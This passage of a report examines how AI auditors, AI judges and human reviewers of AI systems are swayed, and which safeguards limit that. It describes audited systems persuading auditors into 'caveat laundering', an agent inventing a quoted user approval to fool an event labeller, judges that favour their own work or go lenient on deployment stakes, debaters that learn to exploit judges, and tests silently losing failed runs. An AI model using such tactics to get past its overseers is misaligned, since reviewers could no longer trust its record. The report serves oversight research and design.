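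Many uses of AI by regulators may also fall outside the article. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing and the courts. It doesn't specifically mention a drug regulator's document summaries or a financial auditor's search for unusual transactions.

Article 14 does not apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for the listed uses, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

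### Who should audit AI systems

California and dozens of countries want to make audits of AI systems compulsory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The White House would rather have the industry police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official who said that AI companies had the most expertise and could slow down their own models if they considered the situation dire. The existing federal framework is voluntary, and few people in Washington expected the government to act soon.

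The companies have therefore begun looking for evaluators without waiting for a law, and much of the argument is about who is independent enough. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field say it has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

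Commercial firms are one alternative. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many current evaluations measure only performance, and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Syphard's firm would benefit from more demand for broader tests, but his criticism could still be right.

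Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals would have reason to expose each other's faults, but also to exaggerate them. Some people think the arrangement is unlikely because competition is so fierce. OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but told Curi that the public shouldn't have to depend on their goodwill.

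Curi reports objections to evaluators over their marriages, former jobs, political associations and commercial ties, but none over the AI tools they use. Compulsory audits would make those tools more important, because auditors would have far more transcripts than they could read. An audit firm with no personal or financial connection to any AI company could still rely on one company's model to read the evidence against that company.

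## How to measure influence on a verdict

An organisation can measure how an AI assistant affects its verdicts by having reviewers judge the same cases with and without the assistant's input. It needs to calculate the influence effect separately for sound cases, which should pass, and flawed cases, which should fail:

effect on correct approvals = P(approve | sound case, with the AI input) − P(approve | sound case, without it)

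effect on false approvals = P(approve | flawed case, with the AI input) − P(approve | flawed case, without it)

A helpful assistant leads reviewers to approve more sound systems or fewer flawed ones, while an assistant that biases reviewers towards approval leads them to approve more flawed ones. These effects can cancel out in an average. The table gives invented results for reviewers who judge 100 sound and 100 flawed systems.

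| | Sound systems approved | Flawed systems approved | All approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 20 | 90 | 150 |
| Assistant A | 85 | 35 | 120 | 150 |
| Assistant B | 55 | 35 | 90 | 120 |

Assistant A makes reviewers more willing to approve any system. They reach the right verdict 150 times out of 200 with or without it, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the 15 extra false approvals. With Assistant B, reviewers judge both kinds of system less accurately, but the number of approvals stays at 90.

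The effect on accuracy also depends on the share of systems that are flawed. If only 5% of real systems were flawed, Assistant A would raise accuracy from 70.5% to 84% and add 19 correct approvals for each additional false one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false approval does, so the framework in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* weights each kind of error separately.

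Four designs can supply the comparison or the ground truth, and an organisation can combine them.

| Design | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Reviewers who see the AI input and reviewers who don't | Many reviewers who stick to their assigned group |
| Two verdicts | The same reviewer before and after seeing the input | A recorded first verdict |
| Planted defects | Verdicts on cases with known faults | Realistic faults, and clean copies to count false alarms |
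| Swapping | Verdicts on the same case with another author label or another judge | A judge that can start afresh each time |

### Assigning reviewers at random

If chance decides which reviewers see the AI input, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare two policies at the ICML 2026 conference. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others.

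Of the papers left under the looser policy, 940 had reviews from both reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and reviewers randomly assigned to the looser policy. On these papers, the reviewers under the looser policy gave scores that were on average 0.002 points higher on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

However, many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the looser policy. The policies therefore changed the share of reviewers using AI by about 69 percentage points, not 100. If the policy affected scores only through AI use,

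effect of AI use = effect of the policy / difference in the share using AI

Dividing by 0.69 widens the confidence interval to about a tenth of a point either way. But results from a detector of AI-written text suggest that the difference in AI use was much smaller. The detector classified 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomly banned group as human-written, and 35.4% from the other group, a gap of about 13 points. Dividing by 0.13 gives an interval of about half a point either way. Neither measure is reliable, since people may not admit to breaking a rule and the detector can't tell whether a reviewer used AI just to understand a paper. The trial shows that the choice of policy mattered little, but it gives much weaker evidence about the effect of AI use.

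Without random assignment, a difference in verdicts may come from who chose to use AI rather than from the AI itself. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of the ICLR conference in which scores were about 0.14 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews of the same paper. Those reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the ones who did may have been more generous anyway.

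An organisation with few reviewers can randomly assign cases instead, so that each reviewer sees the AI input for some cases and works alone on others. However, reviewers may carry over what they learn from the AI to the cases they judge alone. An auditor who has read 50 AI summaries may start looking for the same things unaided, which would make the measured effect too small. The bail trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* assigned cases this way, and the researchers concentrated on first arrests partly to make carry-over less likely.

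### Recording a first verdict

An easier method is to record a reviewer's verdict, reveal the AI input and ask for a second verdict, as Krishnan did with AI auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. But reviewers can change their minds for other reasons. In Thakkar and colleagues' trial, about 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. Some of them might have done so without it, and only a comparison with a control group can show how many.

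Committing to a verdict can also make people less open to advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's output from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the tool. They reported 65% of the findings that the tool flagged, while the other eleven reported 71%.

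On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the output from the start were right slightly more often when the tool was right (96% versus 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). The size of these differences is uncertain because there were so few participants. Still, a two-verdict test would probably underestimate the influence on auditors who normally read the AI summary first. With an AI auditor, an organisation can avoid this problem by running the second review without the first verdict in the prompt.

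Organisations that can't run an experiment could instead compare verdicts on cases just above and just below the threshold at which a tool flags them. In the same study, the tool displayed a flag whenever its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw its output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it. The X-rays on either side should be fairly similar, so the flag probably caused much of the gap. The flag can't explain the whole gap, because radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the output also reported more findings above the threshold (40% versus 25%), even though they rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the flags.

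### Planting known defects

Planted errors provide the ground truth that the ICML trial lacked. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. An earlier set of errors had been too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

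Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticising everything. The more successful systems did tend to make more comments. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore tested clean copies as well. They planted 357 errors of three levels of severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%. A "clean" paper may contain mistakes of its own, so the researchers had to check whether each alarm was justified.

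An organisation can also plant errors in the AI's advice to test directly whether overseers notice them. *EduPanel* (2026) gave human experts an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of errors that shifted a score by four points but only 29% of those that shifted it by two.

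To measure influence, an evaluator must have reviewers judge the planted cases both with and without the AI input. The result applies only to defects like the planted ones. The evaluator could produce almost any false approval rate by choosing subtler or more obvious defects, and nobody knows how closely planted defects resemble natural ones.

The test also becomes less informative if reviewers recognise the planted cases, because they may then search more carefully than usual. AI reviewers may be good at recognising them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Models might recognise tests less often when nobody asks them to.

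The transcripts' writing style also affected the answers. All the models tested for this found transcripts by Claude models more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. If one model writes the planted cases and another produces the real ones, style alone could reveal which cases were planted. Publishing a test set also makes its cases easier to recognize. Litvak published the planted errors anyway, reasoning that others could easily repeat the exercise with 10 new papers.

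### Changing the label or the judge

A judge is biased if its score for the same work changes with the author label, even when nobody knows the right score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models chose sets of story elements and then scored their own and each other's sets on a seven-point scale. Researchers labelled each set once as the judge's own and once as another language model's. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had actually chosen them.

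Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.1. A label's effect on one criterion may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another. Like Anthropic's label test, this test also doesn't detect any preference for familiar prose.

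Researchers can change any other part of a judge's prompt in the same way. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. They kept clearly safe, subtly harmful and overtly harmful responses separate. When the sentence said that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being released to millions of users, a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of one set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe, down from 33.1%. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences. An evaluator could replace that sentence with the audited system's own explanation and directly measure how much the explanation influences the verdict.

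The 9.8-point fall was the largest shift the study found, so it probably overstates the typical shift. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 results were lenient, but that 58 includes results with no change. Their significance test also treats the results as independent, although each group of three shares a baseline. The judges were older models, so newer ones may respond differently.

The results of replacing the judge are harder to interpret than those of changing a label. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt found between 11.9% and 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. A new judge may therefore reach a different verdict only because it is better or worse at finding faults. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues had to correct for judges' ability when they measured self-preference.

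### How many cases a test needs

Krishnan's auditors made no false approvals in 25 cases when the audited system could not reply, and made them in 12% of cases when it could. The 25 cases are too few to show that the replies caused the false approvals. If the true rate without replies is r, the chance of seeing none in 25 cases is (1 − r)²⁵, which falls to 5% when r is about 11%. This puts the one-sided 95% upper limit at about 11%, just below the 12% seen with replies. The more common two-sided 95% interval extends to about 14%, which includes 12%.

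Showing that false approvals are rare takes many more cases. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of defects, an organisation needs enough planted defects, n, that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299 if reviewers miss none and 473 if they miss one. Even catching all 100 of Litvak's errors would have shown only that a system's miss rate was below about 3%.

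Comparing two groups is more demanding. Suppose an assistant raises the false approval rate from 5% to 10%, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ as the rate without the assistant and p₂ as the rate with it, the number of flawed cases needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

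The number of flawed cases needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% requires about 135 flawed cases per group, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300. If 5% of ordinary cases are flawed, an organisation that didn't plant flawed cases would have to review about 8,600 cases per group to find 430 flawed ones.

Testing an AI judge takes fewer cases because it can judge each case twice from a fresh start, once with the AI input and once without. The measured effect then depends only on the verdicts that change. If the AI input turned 6% of the verdicts from refusals into approvals and 1% from approvals into refusals, the false approval rate would again rise by 5 points, but about 220 cases would be enough to detect the rise.

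A study with human reviewers usually needs more cases than the formula gives, because a lenient reviewer is lenient on many cases. If each reviewer judges m cases and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's verdicts, the organisation should multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 430 cases in each group become about 820, which would take 82 reviewers per group.

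### When nobody knows the right verdict

In real cases, an organisation may learn whether a verdict was right only if the verdict was to approve the system. A refused system never goes into use, so nobody sees whether it would have caused harm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* includes a proof that random assignment partly solves this problem.

Suppose an agency randomly divides 2,000 systems into two equal groups. Unaided reviewers assess the first group and approve 600 systems, 30 of which later cause harm. Reviewers with an assistant assess the second and approve 700, 50 of which cause harm. The second group therefore has 20 more false approvals, but also 80 more approvals of harmless systems (650 rather than 570). Because both groups should contain about the same number of harmless systems, the assistant must have prevented about 80 wrong refusals. The agency can work this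 out without knowing how many harmless systems were refused in either group.

This method showed that the risk tool had not made the bail judge more accurate, although the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had seen them.

The method assumes that the AI input affects outcomes only through the verdict. If developers also read the assistant's report and fixed the faults it described, fewer approved systems would cause harm, and the assistant would seem to have improved the verdicts more than it did. The method also requires harm to appear soon enough and often enough to measure, so it is of little use for rare catastrophes.

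Researchers often use expert opinion as a substitute for ground truth. Fogliato and colleagues relied on majority votes of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed with each other only weakly. At ICML, the area chairs who supervise reviewers rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the looser policy. About half of the difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length, so the chairs may partly have been rewarding length.

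AI panels have a different weakness, which is that their models may share the same blind spots. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from three companies to decide whether each review had found a planted error. The models all agreed 93.5% of the time, but they could all be wrong in those cases.

Some questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, have no correct answer. An experiment can still measure how far an assistant moves someone's verdict on such a question, but it can't show whether the change is an improvement.

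### Influence that builds up slowly

All four designs normally compare verdicts made within a short period. Suppose an auditor approves 20% of flawed systems before she starts using an assistant. After a year of using it, she approves 35%, whether or not she has its input on a particular case. Comparing her verdicts with and without that input would then show no influence, even if the assistant had caused the entire 15-point rise.

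To detect such a change, an organisation could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its auditors and make the others wait a year. It would test both groups at the start and end of the year, with everyone working without the assistant on new cases of similar difficulty. The waiting auditors might use other AI tools, as many ICML reviewers did despite the ban, and the supplier might update the assistant during the year. Repeated tests would be better than a single final test, because the effect can change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that a form of help that had made fact-checkers more accurate no longer did so in a later round.

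The number of auditors also limits what such a trial can detect. However many cases each auditor judges, N auditors provide no more information than N/ρ independent cases. With 20 auditors in each group and a correlation ρ of 0.1, that is 200 cases, less than half of the 430 needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. A regulator or audit firm with that many auditors couldn't reliably detect the rise by adding cases, so it would have to pool results with other organisations.

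## Which safeguards limit the influence, and how well

An audit firm with too few auditors to measure an assistant's influence can still limit it. Researchers have tested or proposed six main safeguards, but mostly in settings other than the review of AI systems, so how each one works is clearer than how much it would help people who audit AI systems.

### Committing to a verdict first

An auditor can record a verdict before hearing the audited party's defence, and reverse it only if the defence contains new evidence. This prevents a skilful explanation alone from turning a refusal into an approval. To do this, an AI auditor has to make one extra pass through the file.

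Krishnan proposed a version of this rule in *Who Audits the Auditors?* to prevent "caveat laundering", his term for turning an unresolved objection into a caveat on an approval. His version exempts an auditor who explains why the objection no longer matters.

Krishnan found that reminding AI auditors to stay independent made unsupported reversals rarer but did not eliminate them. This is the nearest evidence on the rule, which he did not test.

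A strict rule would also block reversals that rest on sound reasoning from old evidence. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), for example, models received school mathematics problems along with a confident but wrong hint, and the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. An AI auditor that didn't know the answers then checked only whether each step supported the conclusion. After this criticism, the model's accuracy rose to 96.6%, although it had received no new facts about the problems. An audited system might likewise point out that the auditor has misread a log, and a strict rule would make the auditor ignore the correction.

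Suppose an auditor raises 100 objections, of which 80 are right and 20 rest on a misreading. After hearing the replies, the auditor wrongly drops 10 of the 80 and rightly drops 15 of the 20. A strict rule against dropping objections would prevent 10 false approvals but cause 15 wrong refusals. The rule is worthwhile for a reviewer who considers a false approval nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, but not for one who considers them equally bad.

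Krishnan's exception would let the auditor accept the 15 good arguments, but probably also some of the 10 bad ones, since an auditor who has been persuaded can usually give a reason. One untested compromise is to send the disputed argument, rewritten in neutral language, to a second auditor who doesn't know that the first changed its mind.

Having overseers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's advice can't help if the persuasion comes earlier, for example from the agent's own account in the transcript. People who commit first may also resist good advice, as the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study did.

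### Judges from different model families

Anthropic used an older Claude model to judge Mythos 5.1. A judge from another company would have no reason to favour Claude's style or name, but it might still make the same mistakes as Claude, which is the kind of overlap that CAPA measures. If two judges are each wrong on a share e of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ,

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

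Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are. Each model chose the better answer in 400 pairs with trusted labels. The models come from three companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge therefore catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, rather than the 92% an independent judge would catch.

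Adding more judges helps less and less. A panel of n judges provides about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten smaller judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation, ρ, can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 here.

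Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

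Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences that models read differently from people. But in Kohli's analysis, differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

It is less clear which kind of diversity helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture or are individually accurate. But the developer made almost no difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. The correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. It fell to 0.07 when they paired a leading model with a smaller open one.

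Mixing strong and weak judges therefore adds more independent information than mixing brands. By a similar calculation, a weak judge that errs on 34% of cases would catch about 55% of a strong judge's mistakes, more than a second strong judge would. But it would also dispute about a third of the strong judge's correct verdicts, and someone would have to settle those disputes. On the 400 pairs, a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of only the three leading models (93.3%).

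Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster judges called decision models. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested.

An independent judge can also be too weak for the job. When Chang and Geng had GPT-4o judge how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to criticism, Claude seemed to tell good criticism from bad. The stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses and found that Claude often gave in to bad criticism.

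Before trusting a panel, an organisation can measure the errors the panel's judges share on a small set of cases with known answers. It should also count each case as one piece of evidence, however many judges voted on it. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when every vote was counted separately.

### AI advisers who argue opposite sides

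In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Two 2024 studies of debate reached different results, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see all the material. An auditor with thousands of transcripts falls between these cases, able to see everything but with time to read only a little. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger. In an experiment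 by Jain and colleagues that year, fact-checkers gained nothing from seeing two opposing explanations.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also endorsed or attacked the solution. A weaker model decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict with test programs or the puzzle's answer.

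Adding a critic reduced the judge's false approvals in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. The reductions ranged from 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. For example, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked solutions much less often after receiving a criticism, and summarised the criticism instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation could test both conditions on its own labelled cases before using a critic.

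Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique, which takes much less work than a full debate, provided most of the benefit. The result comes from tasks with checkable answers, though, and a critic can't test as decisively whether a risk is acceptable.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments in which 507 people judged questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about their topic. In one group, participants read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

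The gain is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other group about 80, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Even after the debate, it did only slightly better than random guessing.

When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people who had read a debate into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

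Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case in groups of three, lone judges with the correct view gave it up more often (25.8%) than lone judges with the wrong view (17.7%). Mixing different models within each group reversed this pattern. A panel of identical judges should therefore vote without discussion.

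Developers could also use debate in training, where the debaters learn from the judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which this reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, so this kind of training can teach models to influence the judgments meant to check them.

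### Random re-checks by people

An organisation can have people re-check a random sample of verdicts, using the full record and no AI input. Suppose AI input has swayed k verdicts, and each verdict has a probability r of being in the sample. A given swayed verdict escapes with probability 1 − r, and all k escape with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. If every re-check is accurate,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

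With r = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Share re-checked | 1 swayed verdict | 5 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% |

If the re-checkers recognise only half of the swayed verdicts they see, r is effectively 2.5%, and the 64% falls to 40%. They could miss the other half if they have worked with the same assistant for years and share its blind spots.

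Re-checking a 5% sample of verdicts can reveal a problem but corrects little of it. In the 64% example, the sample covers on average one in every 20 swayed verdicts, and the other 19 stand unless the organisation then reviews the rest. If there is only one disastrous approval, the sample will probably miss it. It makes more sense to re-check every verdict with very high stakes and sample the others.

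An organisation that re-checks verdicts must also distinguish the AI's influence from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Suppose the AI sways 20 of 1,000 verdicts, and reviewers re-check 50 at random and disagree with 10% of the sound ones. They will record about six disagreements, only one of which involves a swayed verdict. To identify the AI's influence, the organisation would have to ask why the two reviewers disagreed in each case, or compare disagreement rates for verdicts reached with and without AI.

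The assistant should have no part in choosing the sample, so the passages AI picked out for METR's investigators would not count as a random check. The main obstacle is the amount of reading. A 5% sample of the 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 would be about 205 transcripts.

### Rules that software can check

Some questions in a review don't require an overall judgment. For example, whether an agent obtained approval before deleting a file depends on which events happened and in what order. To answer such questions, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label the events at each step of a log and ordinary software to check whether the sequence breaks a rule.

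The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, the software replaces the rule with whatever remains to be satisfied. Suppose an agent must pick up a package and later put it down. Once the log records the pick-up, the remaining rule is "eventually put it down". If a step makes the remaining rule impossible to satisfy, the software reports a violation and lists the steps that led to it.

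Alamdari and colleagues tested this on logs of AI agents in a delivery simulation, a cooking game and a science game. The rule checker, using event labels from small language models, detected violations more reliably than much larger models that judged the logs without it. Giving the large models correct labels did not reliably help, so their main weakness was reasoning about sequences. In a separate test, smaller models began to make mistakes on a simple rule once two relevant events were about 10 steps apart.

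The comparison favours the rule checker in one respect, because the researchers defined the right answers by running the same software on perfect labels. The comparison shows that the method applies a written rule accurately, but not that the rule covers everything a reviewer should care about.

The audited system might persuade the model that labels the events, though it can't persuade the rule checker. If an agent invents a quotation in which the user approves a deletion, the labelling model may record an approval, and the rule checker will find no violation because it applies the rule correctly to a false label. The mathematical guarantee that every reported violation is real holds only if the labels are perfect. In the experiments, labelling accuracy was 98–99% in the science game but only 77–79% in the delivery simulation. Even at 99% accuracy, a log with 100 independent labels has a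 63% chance of containing at least one error.

Badly written rules can also fail without warning. "Every invoice must eventually be paid" can never produce a violation, because payment might still come after the log ends, so the rule's author has to add a deadline. Many standards, such as "the disclosure must be adequate", are hard to write as rules.

Software could, however, enforce the first safeguard. When an auditor objects that a fact is missing, the software could block approval until the file contains either new evidence or a written reason for dropping the objection. It couldn't check whether the reason was good, but people re-checking verdicts could prioritize cases where an objection was dropped.

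### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best field evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

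The experiment made four changes for these plants:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid, which was often too little to cover proper measurements.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
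- **Bonuses.** In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

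Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their working conditions and not from hiring better auditors. Krishnan similarly argues that, for AI, independence is a property of the system around a model rather than of the model itself.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each part. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. The researchers also warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

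Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which funded the research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which plant.

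Random assignment is probably the easiest feature to apply to AI auditors. A developer that runs its own audit can try several judges, prompts and background materials and publish the most favourable result. Slater and colleagues' experiments showed how much such settings can matter. An outside body could prevent this by drawing the judge and settings at random from an approved list after the developer submits its system. But few AI models are capable enough to judge the leading systems, and those few share many errors, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from.

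Fixed pay matters only for the people and companies involved, since an AI judge earns nothing. Overseers can also depend on a developer for access. METR took no fee from OpenAI but needed its permission to investigate, so a central fund would have to come with a guaranteed right of access.

Re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. The engineers in Gujarat could take a new sample from the same chimney and measure it in the same units, but no instrument measures whether an AI system is safe. Re-checks of AI auditors would work best on planted defects and questions of fact.

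The bonuses could backfire. The equivalent for an AI judge is training it to reach verdicts that re-checkers confirm, which could teach it to please the re-checkers. Rosu and Wang's AI auditor learned to exaggerate its findings when they rewarded it similarly.

Gujarat's auditors were also able to report accurately and did so once they had a reason to. If an AI judge misses a fault because it shares the audited system's blind spot, it is unable to detect that fault, and better incentives for the audit firm can't directly fix this.

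### What remains uncovered

As tested, none of the six safeguards covers AI systems that build or repair the tests. If a software fix discards failed runs, every judge, critic and re-checker will see the same incomplete record. Gujarat's engineers avoided a similar problem by taking their own measurements. An organisation could likewise repeat a sample of its tests with software that no AI system under review has modified.

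A gradual change in the overseer's standards is hard to prevent. Written rules don't drift, but they cover only questions precise enough for software to check. Rotating the auditors may not help if they all use the same assistant.

| Channel | Safeguards that limit it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The audited system's explanations | Committing first, an independent critic, software rules, re-checks | Explanations inside the transcript, false events that a labeller believes |
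| An AI assistant's summaries and advice | Committing first, an opposing adviser, re-checks from the full record | Omissions that nobody looks for |
| A biased AI judge | Judges from other families, random assignment, re-checks | Mistakes that all the available judges share |
| Tests that AI builds or repairs | None | Lost runs, loopholes and badly designed scenarios |
| Slow change in the overseer's standards | Software rules, in part | Changes in how seriously overseers take a fault |
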